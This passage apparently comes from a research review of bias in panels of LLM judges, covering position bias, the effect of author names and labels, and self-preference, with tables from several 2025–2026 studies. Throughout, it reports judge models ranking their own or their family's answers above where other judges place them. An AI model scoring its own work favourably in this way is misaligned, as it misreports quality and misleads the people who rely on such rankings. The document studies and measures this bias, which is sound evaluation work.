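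Councils usually ask for a ranking of the whole list, and the evidence on position bias in such rankings is thinner and more mixed. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports 15,000 rankings of five answers, with a new random order for each call. An answer's chance of ranking first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) found a much larger effect when judges ranked texts by how funny or persuasive they were. In the worst setting, Qwen 72B put the text listed first in last place in 72.5% of 375 lists, but in another setting it did so in only 4% of 75. With five texts, chance would give 20%. A council that always lists the same model first could therefore help or harm that model.

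### Choosing a scheme

The costs below are for one question on a panel of four models that all judge all four answers.

| Scheme | Judge calls | Data lost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order per judge | 4 | None | Noise on a single question |
| Balanced rotation, one order per judge | 4 | None | Judges with different position effects do not cancel exactly |
| Balanced rotation, all four orders for every judge | 16 | None | Cost |
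| All six pairs in both orders | 48 | Inconsistent verdicts, if discarded | Cost, and a distorted lead |
| Statistical correction afterwards | None extra | None | Needs many verdicts and a realistic model |

In a *balanced rotation*, every answer appears once in every position. For four models, the orders are Ash–Birch–Cedar–Elm, Birch–Cedar–Elm–Ash, Cedar–Elm–Ash–Birch and Elm–Ash–Birch–Cedar. Giving each judge one of these orders takes no more work than a random shuffle, but the program should change which judge gets which order from question to question. Otherwise, every judge could always get its own answer first, and a preference for the first position would look exactly like self-preference.

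Exact balance seems to matter little. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) compared ten balanced orders, ten random orders and one fixed order repeated ten times, using six open-weight judges on two sets of human-rated texts. In ten of the 12 combinations of judge and text set, balanced and random orders agreed with the human ratings about equally well. Balanced orders clearly beat the repeated fixed order in eight, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. For judges that benefited, the first three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from all ten, and the first five gave about 85%. The study shuffled the score options in a marking scheme rather than competing answers, so the numbers may differ for a council. Random orders would probably still do about as well as balanced ones, because that result depends on averaging and not on what is shuffled.

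When a single answer matters, it therefore makes sense to have each judge assess the candidates in a few random orders. *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions* (2026), which covers a system that translates puns, reports that position still influenced which candidate the judges selected even though the program randomised the order. It also suggests judging under several orders. For a league table based on a thousand questions, one random order per judge is enough.

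Asking in both orders suits studies that compare answers in pairs. The number of pairs grows quickly, from six for four models to 190 for twenty, and discarding inconsistent verdicts can remove much of the data. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) asked in both orders and discarded inconsistent verdicts on pairs of coding answers from chatbots. GPT-5 agreed with users on 62.3% of the pairs it judged consistently, and Llama-3.1-70B on 66.8%. Over all pairs, the figures were 51.6% and 27.8%. If the lower figures count every discarded pair as a disagreement, as their size suggests, GPT-5 judged about 83% of pairs consistently and Llama about 42%. Llama looks like the better judge only if one ignores the pairs it judged inconsistently. The discarded pairs are also likely to be the close ones, where users most need help.

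Statistical correction needs no extra calls. It estimates the position effect from the verdicts and removes it, if the program has recorded the order of each comparison. Zhang and colleagues prove why having both orders makes this possible. If d is the judge's preference for Ash over Elm in log-odds and β is the position effect, the verdicts reflect d + β when Ash comes first and d − β when Elm comes first. Half the sum of the two gives d, and half the difference gives β. With only one order, the data give only d + β, so d and β can't be separated.

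*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that with three or more models, position bias can be corrected even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose Ash always comes before Birch, Birch before Cedar, and Ash before Cedar. If a, b and c are the judge's scores for the three models and β is the effect of coming first, the log-odds that the first answer wins are a − b + β, b − c + β and a − c + β. Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves β. The method assumes that preferences add up across pairs, which may not be true of real judges.

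Cai and colleagues tested their correction on more than 410,000 verdicts, which they had collected from 21 judges with the answers in both orders. In one test, they used five order-sensitive judges and swapped the order in only 5% of comparisons. A pooled analysis that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the corrected analysis stayed stable. Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 existing verdicts and found that a correction could also change which model won. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, it moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude v1, in agreement with human votes.

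No such correction works for rankings from the default LLM Council, because its judges see the whole list of answers in the same order every time. Every score for GPT-5.1 contains q_1 + b(1), and every score for Gemini contains q_2 + b(2). A model's quality therefore can't be separated from the effect of its position, however many questions the council answers.

### Letters, and preferences that follow the answer

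The neutral labels may also affect the judgements. "Response A" could benefit, for example, because A is also the top grade. Most tests can't separate this effect from that of position, because they always give the letter A to the first answer, as *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) does in its code-judging experiments. A study of the causes would have to vary letters and positions separately. A council only needs to assign the letters after shuffling, which spreads both effects evenly over the authors. If it shuffles the answers but always labels Ash's "Response A", Ash keeps any advantage the letter gives.

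When each judge sees the answers in a different order, "Response A" means a different answer in each review. The program therefore has to replace the letters with a common set of labels before passing the reviews to a chairman.

Shuffling does not reduce self-preference. In the position-effect model, a bonus that Ash gives its own answer is part of q, the quality Ash sees, and follows the answer to every position. If Ash adds half a point to its own work, the average over all orders still contains the full half point. Mikhailov and colleagues used verdicts from both orders, and in nine of the twelve pairings between a judge and a related model, the judge still favoured its own family compared with human annotators and unrelated judges.

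Family preference is also harder to correct for afterwards than position bias. Liu and colleagues include it as a separate term in their statistical model, but show that it can be impossible to estimate. Suppose all the judges and answers come from the models of two developers, A and B, and every judge rates the two developers' answers as equal. The answers may be equally good, or A's may be better, with A's judges underrating A's answers and B's judges overrating B's by the same amount. Both explanations predict the same verdicts whichever order the answers are shown in. Verdicts from a third developer's model can show which is right, provided that model favours neither A nor B.

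## Experiments that change only the name on a text

Shuffling evens out the effect of position, but not the effect of an author's name. The most direct way to measure the name's effect is to show a judge the same text twice and change only the claimed author. In the earlier notation, the quality Q and the irrelevant features Z stay the same, and the name is the only part of the context C that differs, so any change in the verdict beyond random noise must come from the name. This works without knowing how good the text is, and it avoids the problem in the WSDM experiment, where famous authors may also have written better papers.

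False labels make the design more informative. Suppose Ash scores one of its own answers and one of Elm's, each under both names.

| | Labelled "Ash" | Labelled "Elm" |
|---|---|---|
| Ash's answer | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Elm's answer | 7.5 | 6.9 |

Ash scores either answer 0.6 points higher when it is labelled "Ash" instead of "Elm", which is the effect of the name. It also scores its own answer 0.5 points above Elm's when both have the same label. The table doesn't show whether Ash's answer is better or Ash favours its own style. Hiding the names would remove only the 0.6-point effect.

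The table also doesn't show why the name "Ash" raises the scores Ash gives. Ash may favour the name because it recognises it as its own, or because it associates "Ash" with good work, as any other judge might. Testing other judges would help separate these explanations. If Birch, Cedar and Elm also add about 0.6 points for "Ash", the name has a good reputation. If only Ash does, self-preference is the likelier explanation.

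### Reputation or self-preference

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three models then judged all 30 posts, including their own, under four labelling conditions. They voted for the best post on each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

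| Condition | ChatGPT's posts | Gemini's posts | Claude's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | – | – |
| True labels | "ChatGPT" | "Gemini" | "Claude" |
| First swap | "Gemini" | "Claude" | "ChatGPT" |
| Second swap | "Claude" | "ChatGPT" | "Gemini" |

Without labels, ChatGPT gave 50% of its votes to its own posts, Gemini 45.3% and Claude 46.7%. With true labels, the figures were 44.66%, 11.32% and 60%, so the average fell from 47% to 39%. All three should have risen if names mainly helped judges to vote for themselves. Under these labels, every judge gave Claude's posts between 54% and 60% of its votes, while ChatGPT gave Gemini's posts 1.34% and Claude gave them none.

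Without labels, Gemini gave its own posts 45.3% of its votes, while the other two judges gave them between 7% and 12%. With true labels, the share Gemini gave its own posts fell to 11.32%, close to what the other judges had given them without labels. The name "Gemini" apparently counted against a post even when Gemini was the judge, which happened to cancel most of its self-preference. In this panel, hiding the names would have removed a reputation bias but increased self-voting.

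Saraf and colleagues write that in the first swap the judges consistently favoured the posts they believed to be their own, but two of their figures for that condition contradict this. Gemini gave 51.35% of its votes to the posts labelled "Claude", which Gemini had written, so the posts labelled "Gemini", which ChatGPT had written, must have received less than half. Claude gave 54.15% of its votes to the posts labelled "ChatGPT", which Claude had written, so the posts labelled "Claude" must also have received less than half.

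The votes fit better with a poor reputation for "Gemini" and a good one for "Claude", together with some preference for the judge's own text. Claude's vote for its own posts was 46.7% without a label, 60% under "Claude", 54.15% under "ChatGPT" and 18.48% under "Gemini". Replacing Claude's name with ChatGPT's therefore lowered the vote by about 6 points, and replacing ChatGPT's with Gemini's lowered it by another 36. ChatGPT's vote for its own posts also fell by 24.2 points, to about 26%, under Gemini's name.

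But each swap changes three names at once, and the votes have to add up to 100%. When Claude's posts were labelled "Gemini", ChatGPT's were labelled "Claude", so the drop to 18.48% combines a penalty for the name "Gemini" with a preference for the name "Claude". The ratings don't have this problem, because a judge can rate all three posts highly. They moved in the same direction as the votes, but by 12 percentage points at most. Ratings for informativeness changed the most, and those for conciseness hardly changed.

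Part of the difference between votes and ratings is arithmetic. If a judge rates two posts 8.2 and 8.1, a bonus of 0.2 for the name on the lower-rated post barely changes the ratings but reverses the vote. Councils ask for rankings, so even a weak name effect could change their results when the answers are of similar quality.

The sample has only ten titles, so a judge that switches all its votes on one title moves its vote share by ten points. A figure such as 44.66% can't come from ten votes, so the judges must have voted several times on each title, but Saraf and colleagues don't give the number of repeats or any margins of error. Repeated votes on the same posts also provide little evidence of how the judges would vote on other posts. The drop in Gemini's votes is large and appears with all three judges, so it is probably real for these models, but ChatGPT's change from 50% to 44.66%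 is too small to interpret.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) object in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that real model names mix the effects of self-preference and reputation. They therefore told judges only that a piece of work was "your own selection" or came from "another language model".

They also removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, and the same ten models judged the resulting 300 selections. Since every selection used sentences from the same list, no judge could recognise its own wording.

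For each judge, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored about equally without labels. Each judge had only 30 selections of its own, so some appear in more than one pair. The judge then scored both selections in each pair under both labels, three times each, on four seven-point scales.

| | Labelled "your own" | Labelled "another language model" |
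|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selections | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Other models' selections | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label "your own" raised scores by about 0.43 points regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. The rows are almost identical because of the matching, so this comparison can't detect a preference based on the content.

Averaged over the ten judges, the label "your own" raised scores by about 0.15 points compared with the earlier unlabelled scores, and "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28. Most of the 0.43-point gap therefore came from a penalty for work attributed to other models. Six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only did the former, and GPT-5.5 only did the latter. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under either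 label.

The result partly held for research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, which another model rewrote in a more uniform style. On ten-point scales, telling a judge that a proposal was its own raised the overall score by about 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the label did more than add a general bonus.

### A null result with real names

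A council that showed names would normally label an answer "Claude" rather than "your own". That label would cause self-preference only if the judge recognised the name as its own and then favoured the answer because of it. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) tested this with real names and found no overall effect.

Malacaria and Zhang asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to choose security measures that would protect a computer network within a budget. The four models then rated the plans on a scale from "very bad" (1) to "excellent" (6), at first without names. In the second round, ChatGPT's plan carried the name "Claude", Claude's plan "Gemini", Gemini's plan "Grok" and Grok's plan "ChatGPT". Each judge saw its own name on a plan that another model had written, and the researchers compared its rating with the one it had given the same plan when the plan was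 unnamed.

With four judges and 27 combinations of network and budget, there were 108 comparisons. The average and median changes were both 0.0. By judge, the average was +0.33 for ChatGPT, +0.11 for Claude, −0.26 for Gemini and −0.19 for Grok.

The judges did react to other labels. When Malacaria and Zhang labelled a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44. Labelling the best plan "poor strategy" lowered its rating by 0.44. The null result therefore can't be explained by judges ignoring labels, although these labels aren't equivalent to a model's name because they describe the plan's quality.

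Malacaria and Zhang's averages leave room for a small effect. They give no margins of error, but if the individual changes had a standard deviation of about one step on the scale, the 95% margin would be about ±0.19 for the overall average and ±0.38 for each judge. None of the four judges' averages would then clearly differ from zero, and a bonus of 0.15 points, the size that Chae and colleagues found for "your own" compared with no label, could easily go unnoticed.

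The comparison with the anonymous baseline may also have masked a small bonus for the judge's own name. In the anonymous round, the judges rated eight plans together, including some weak ones, but the renamed test covered only the four models' plans. If the judges saw just those four, the stronger competition could have lowered the ratings.

The result is good evidence against a large preference for one's own name among these judges, but it provides little evidence about whether some names raise ratings from all judges. If all four judges had rated ChatGPT's plan higher because it carried the name "Claude", only the Claude judge's rating of that plan would have entered the 108 comparisons.

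### No agreed ranking of names

In the study by Saraf and colleagues, all three judges favoured texts labelled "Claude" and penalised those labelled "Gemini". Newer evidence gives little sign of similar agreement among later judges, which one might expect if models learn reputations from the same articles and forum posts.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) changed only the filenames of four texts he had written himself and never put online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, a teaching assignment, a model exam answer in economics and an excerpt from a book. Each appeared either as a plain "Document" or as a document "from" Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing in every version of every text 152 times, on a scale from 0 to 10. Because a person had written all four texts, none of the models could have been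 favouring its own prose.

| Judge | Rival models' names compared with no name | Own name compared with rivals' names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.28 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.18 | +0.05 |

Claude gave texts higher scores when they carried a rival's name, and Gemini gave them lower scores. Only Gemini scored texts higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, and the difference was slight.

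The averages are small partly because large effects cancel out. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but it scored the book excerpt 0.56 points lower, the chess article 0.49 lower and the assignment 0.09 lower. These differences average to −0.10, even though three of the four are about half a point or more. Half a point is a sizeable shift here, because Claude's average scores for the four texts spanned only 1.9 points.

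Popov describes his effects as smaller than those in the blog-post study, where ratings moved by up to 12 percentage points, or 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. But he is comparing his averages with that study's maximum. His own largest difference between two filenames on the same text was 0.85 points, so the gap between the studies is smaller than it looks.

With so many repetitions, the figures are precise for these four texts, but they are weak evidence about other texts. Popov therefore ran a second experiment with 90 texts, which models from the same three developers wrote from 30 briefs. He estimated how much of the variation due to labels was the same from text to text. It was 64% for GPT, 63% for Gemini and 18% for Claude. Subtracting the average effect of each name would therefore correct GPT's or Gemini's scores reasonably well. It would remove only a small part of the problem for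 Claude, where the effect of a name depends mostly on the text it is attached to.

The effect of a name may also depend on how the judge receives the text. In the main experiment, the filename was part of the prompt, and the label "Claude" raised the average score Claude gave the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. Popov then had Claude Opus start separate sessions of Claude Sonnet and pass them the same text. The scores were 5.57 without the name and 5.58 with it. When the Sonnet sessions opened the text as a file, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an informal check with one model and one text, but it suggests that a name effect measured in one system may not hold in another, even for the same judge.

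A well-known name can also draw a judge towards a wrong answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues asked judges to choose between correct and incorrect code. A note attributed the code listed first to "the well-known model AlphaCode2" and the other to "an anonymized system". Because the correct answers were known, the results can show whether the name made the judge more accurate or only more likely to pick the named answer.

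For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, it was the latter. The table shows how often it chose the code listed first.

| Task | First answer correct: no note → note | First answer wrong: no note → note |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 61.0% → 66.1% | 55.7% → 61.3% |
| Repairing code | 67.4% → 72.5% | 50.7% → 57.5% |
| Writing tests | 62.4% → 60.7% | 62.0% → 63.0% |

On the first two tasks, the judge chose an answer 5 to 7 percentage points more often when it carried the name, whether the code was right or wrong. On the third, the name made almost no difference. A note attributing the first answer to the judge's "own model family" had no consistent effect on this judge. That result is closer to the null result of Malacaria and Zhang than to the findings of Chae and colleagues.

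Zhao and colleagues also report that an unspecified GPT model's accuracy on the test-writing task fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when the correct answer carried the AlphaCode2 name, but this figure is weak evidence. They tested 11 notes on three tasks with the correct answer listed first, and in all 33 cases the change in GPT's overall accuracy matches the change for another judge, Qwen3-4B, to two decimal places. Two models tested separately would not produce such a match, so whatever the explanation, the GPT results can't count as independent evidence. Qwen3-4B itself gave a usable verdict in only about 44% of cases.

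The most widely shared preference is for human names over model names. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people and LLM judges identical content labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Both trusted it more with the human label. The LLM judges also put more attention, meaning the weight a model gives to parts of its input, on the label than on the content. In Popov's second experiment, all three judges gave the model-written texts between 0.11 and 0.13 points more under a human name than under a model's. Claude, however, had leaned towards model names on Popov's human-written texts. In a council where every answer comes from a model, this preference gives no member an advantage over another.

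### When a label matters most

Labels influence judges more when the prompt gives less guidance. Malacaria and Zhang repeated their test of the mislabelled poor plan with less precise instructions. When the prompt told judges to assess how far each plan reduced the risk of a successful attack, the poor plan labelled "optimal defender" scored higher than the truly optimal plan in 26% of cases. When the prompt asked more loosely about strengths and weaknesses, this happened in 43% of cases. When it also asked for numerical scores instead of categories such as "good" or "bad", the share rose to 71%.

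The experiment used a claim of quality instead of a model's name, so its percentages don't apply directly to names. But the default LLM Council also asks its members for strengths and weaknesses without defining a good answer. If names work in a similar way, they would have more influence under that kind of prompt than under a detailed marking scheme.

Labels may affect hard judgements more than easy ones. A name that adds a few tenths of a point to an answer's score won't change the verdict when one answer is clearly better, but it may decide the verdict when the answers are close or the judge can't tell whether either is correct. An experiment that averages over easy and hard cases would then understate the effect on the hard ones, where a council's ranking is most likely to matter.

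### The name compared with the text

An experiment that changes only the name can't measure bias that enters through the text, because holding the text fixed cancels it out. In the example with Ash and Elm, the 0.5-point difference between the rows would remain even if nobody had tested any labels. Only a different comparison can show whether that difference reflects quality or bias.

Popov's second experiment measures both the effect of the name and self-preference without names, using the same judges and texts. For the first, he compared the scores a judge gave to its own family's texts under its own name and under its rivals' names. For the second, he used the scores given under the plain filename. He estimated how strict each judge was and how good each model's texts were, using only the scores that judges gave to other families' texts. He then calculated how far each judge's scores for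 its own family's texts exceeded what these estimates predicted.

| Judge | Own name instead of rivals' names | Own family's text, no name shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.02 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.16 | +0.55 |

When texts carried no name, GPT still preferred those from its own family, and this preference was almost twenty times as large as the effect of the name. For Gemini, it was about three and a half times as large. Claude marked its own family's texts down when they carried no name, and its name made no reliable difference.

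The second column is less certain than the first. It comes from only three judges and three writers, and the calculation assumes that a judge's strictness and a writer's quality simply add up. It also treats the other two judges' scores as the standard of quality, and those scores may be wrong. If GPT scored its family's texts higher because of real strengths that Claude's and Gemini's scores missed, the method would count that as self-preference. Still, only a large error in that standard could reverse the comparison for GPT, whose name added just 0.02 points.

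## The same answers judged with and without names

Popov's false filenames isolate the effect of a label, but a council that showed names would show the true names on all the answers at once. The most direct test of blinding is therefore to have the same judges assess the same answers twice, once with the true names and once without.

### Eight models on 620 clinical questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, ran this test with two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. They used 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the medical platform OpenEvidence. The questions covered 30 specialties, and each model answered every question once, in the role of the relevant specialist.

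The same eight models then judged the answers. In the main experiment, each judge saw all eight answers to a question without names, in a random order drawn separately for each judge and question. It scored them for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked them from best to worst without ties. The protocol is close to that of Gao and colleagues because every judge also ranked its own answer.

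### Answer Rank Bias

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be right. Ansari and colleagues therefore compare the place a model gives its own answer with the places the other judges give the same answer. They call the difference *Answer Rank Bias*. For one question and the answer by model j, it is

D_j = (1/(J − 1)) Σ r_kj − r_jj, summed over all judges k other than j

where J is the number of judges and r_kj is the place that judge k gives the answer. First place counts as 1, so a positive value means that the model ranks its own answer higher than the others do.

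In the earlier example of a four-model council, Ash ranked its own answer first, while Birch, Cedar and Elm ranked it first, second and third. The others' average rank is 2, so Ash's Answer Rank Bias is 2 − 1 = +1. Birch ranked its own answer second, while the others ranked it third, fourth and fourth. Birch's bias is therefore 3.67 − 2 = +1.67, the highest on the panel, although its answer came last overall.

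Because all the judges rank the same text, an answer's quality isn't mistaken for self-preference. Neither are tastes that all the judges share. In this study, an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher, but a shared preference for length would not by itself make a model rank its own answer differently from how the other judges rank it.

Without names, the models favoured their own answers by an average of 1.22 places over all judges and questions, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.26. Correcting for position did not change this average. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. The average places in the table are derived from the win rates and mean ranks in the study.

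| Model | Average place from itself | Average place from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
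| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

Even on a panel of eight, this changed the order. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, when its own votes counted. It fell behind Sonnet when each answer's average included only the other seven judges.

The judges' blind self-preference was about the same with or without a marking scheme. On 100 of the questions, they also ranked the answers without the five criteria, and the average was +1.26. Malacaria and Zhang, by contrast, had found that labels had more influence when the prompt gave less guidance.

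### Why win rates mislead

The table's last column gives the share of comparisons in which a judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's. If 50% were neutral, Claude Opus 5 would look extremely biased and Qwen 3.5 122B would seem to underrate itself.

The other judges' rankings, however, imply a win rate of about 86% for Claude's answers and 20% for Qwen's. Claude gave itself a win rate about 14 percentage points higher than the others did, and Qwen gave itself one about 10 points higher. The large gap between the two models' win rates mostly reflects how good the other judges thought each model's answers were.

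The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the models conducted 200 simulated consultations with a patient. When the judges saw only the first two turns, Qwen 3.5 122B had the best conversations on the panel and a win rate of 72.6%. With all eight turns visible, its conversations ranked last and its win rate fell to 29.9%. Its Answer Rank Bias was positive in both cases, at +0.62 for two turns and +0.41 for eight.

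Answer Rank Bias has its own distortions at the top and bottom of the list. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 2.0 on average, so its bias could not exceed about +1.0, and it came close to that limit. Claude Opus may favour itself as strongly as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had much more room to move up. At the bottom, random errors tend to push an answer up, because it can't fall much further. If Qwen's rankings are noisier than the other judges', part of its apparent self-preference is noise.

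### What changed when the judges saw the names

For 200 randomly chosen questions, Ansari and colleagues repeated the judging with the true model name on every answer.

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias without names | With names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.78 | +0.54 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.23 | +1.11 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.98 | +0.88 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.98 | +2.90 | −0.09 |
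| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.26 | +2.17 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.71 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.22 | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.76 | +0.78 | +0.02 |
| All judges | +1.24 | +1.15 | −0.09 |

Self-preference was slightly weaker with names. The average change was −0.094 places, with a 95% interval from −0.148 to −0.040. This is about 8% of the bias without names, equivalent to each judge moving its own answer down one place in about one ranking out of eleven. Only Claude Opus's change remained statistically significant after a correction for testing eight judges.

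The study doesn't establish why the names had this effect. The judges may all associate "Claude Opus 5" with good answers and "Qwen 3.8 27B" with weaker ones. Seeing the names would then make their rankings more alike, and each judge would rank its own answer closer to where the others rank it. A judge may also mark its own answer down when its name is shown. In the blog-post experiment by Saraf and colleagues, true names also reduced self-voting, largely because Gemini voted for itself much less.

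The large bias that remained without names suggests that the text is its source, whatever caused the small drop. If the label caused self-preference, the bias should have been close to zero without names and higher with them. Without names, a judge has only the text and position of each answer to go on, and the random order rules out position. Besides style, the cause could be the evidence a model chooses to cite or medical opinions it holds both when answering and when judging.

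In the story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues, where no judge saw its own wording, self-preference disappeared without labels. After adjustment for selection quality and judge strictness, the judges slightly disfavoured their own selections. This suggests that a model's own prose contributes to self-preference, although choosing story elements also involves less reasoning and factual knowledge than answering a clinical question.

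The comparison can't show whether judges recognise their own text. Figures with and without names would be nearly equal if GPT-5.6 Sol could already identify its own answer, because the name would add no information. They could also be nearly equal if it favoured that kind of answer without recognising it as its own.

### How far the medical result reaches

A blinded review by physicians was still incomplete when Ansari and colleagues published the study, so each judge's rankings can only be compared with those of the other seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol might be right about its own answers and the others wrong, but all eight models can't be right about their own answers. The average rank of eight answers is 4.5 in any correct order. The models gave their own answers an average rank of 3.4, so they ranked them about one place too high on average. Only an outside standard can show which models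 did so.

Each model wrote only one answer per question, and each judge ranked each set only once under each condition. The margins of error therefore describe how the results vary between questions, not how much a judge's ranking would change if it ranked the same set again. They apply only to these eight models, not to LLM judges in general.

The prompt told the judges not to infer which model had written an answer. This may have reduced self-preference in the blind round, if judges can recognise their own work and followed the instruction. A council without such an instruction could have a larger bias than the study found.

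The study also doesn't separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers by other models in its family. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer.

Even so, the two averages together suggest that the models favoured their siblings. If GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own answer by 1.22 places and GPT-5.6 Terra treated that answer as an outsider would, the average family effect would be about 0.6 places, half the figure in the study. If both judges carry equal weight in the average, a family effect of 1.27 requires siblings to favour each other's answers by more than one place. Dropping only the self-votes would then leave much of the bias.

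### The merchant-risk study

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judging with and without names on a much smaller set of texts. The researchers, from the payments company Visa, asked five models to explain which kinds of merchant carry a low or high risk of fraud, refunds and disputed payments. Each model wrote one set of five short explanations, from "very low risk" to "very high risk". The models then scored all five sets from 0 to 10, first with the writers' real names and then with the labels "Expert 1" to "Expert 5".

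Hiding the names changed a score by 0.23 points on average, and by 0.60 at most. The panel's overall order stayed the same: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Perplexity Sonar. All five judges put Claude's text first in both rounds, but some individual rankings changed considerably below first place. For example, GPT-5.1 ranked Grok's text last with names shown and second with names hidden.

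Wang and colleagues measured self-preference as the score a model gave its own text minus the average score from the other four judges. Gemini and Grok scored their own text well above the others' average, while GPT and Claude scored theirs below it. Without names, all five models' deviations kept the same sign but were 25.8% smaller on average, which looks like a modest benefit of blinding.

However, the measure doesn't allow for strictness, so a judge that gives everyone low scores will seem self-critical. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. The published scores make it possible to correct for the judges' strictness and the texts' quality, much as Popov did. The last two columns show how far each model's score for itself exceeds what strictness and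 quality would predict.

| Judge | Reported, with names | Reported, without names | Corrected, with names | Corrected, without names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.19 | −0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 | +0.60 | +0.75 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +0.54 | +0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.21 | +0.30 |

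After the correction, the deviations are larger without names for four of the five judges. Gemini, for example, lowered its score for its own text by 0.18 points when names were removed, but lowered its scores for the other four by an average of 0.32, so it favoured itself more relative to the others.

Converting the scores to ranks gives yet another result, with less self-preference when names are hidden. The judges gave their own texts an average place of 2.4 with names and 2.8 without, where 3 would be neutral. But the difference comes from just two judges that each moved their own text down one place, and one of them, GPT-5.1, did so because of a gap of 0.02 points. The study therefore doesn't establish whether names increase or reduce self-preference. As in the medical study, however, most of the deviation remains without names.

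The scores are less reliable than they appear. Wang and colleagues describe ten independent scoring runs for each pair, but under the published prompt, the judge is supposed to carry out all ten runs and report their average. A model can write down an average without scoring the text ten times. The total should also equal the average of the five criteria, but in three of the 25 named scores it differs by 0.2 to 0.4 points, which is about as large as the effect of the names.

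The label "Expert" isn't neutral either. It suggests a human author, and Sun and colleagues found that LLM judges trust text more when they believe a person wrote it. The numbers also followed a fixed order, with GPT-5.1 always Expert 1.

### Names and the verdicts on other models

Answer Rank Bias does not measure reputation bias, which blinding is also meant to prevent. If the name "Claude Opus 5" raised Claude's answer by one place with every judge that had not already ranked it first, the league table might change even if no judge favoured itself. Measuring reputation bias requires comparing the scores that other models give the same answer with and without the name of the model that wrote it.

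Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, made this comparison with 12 models, which wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored every answer from 1 to 10. The models scored the answers once with names in a random order, once without names in a random order, and once without names in a fixed order. The effect of a model's name is the average score the other 11 models gave its answers with names, minus the average they gave without names, using only the random-order rounds.

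Showing names raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others, even though the prompt told judges not to try to identify authors and to ignore writing style. A council that shows names could therefore give some members an advantage even if it excludes all self-votes.

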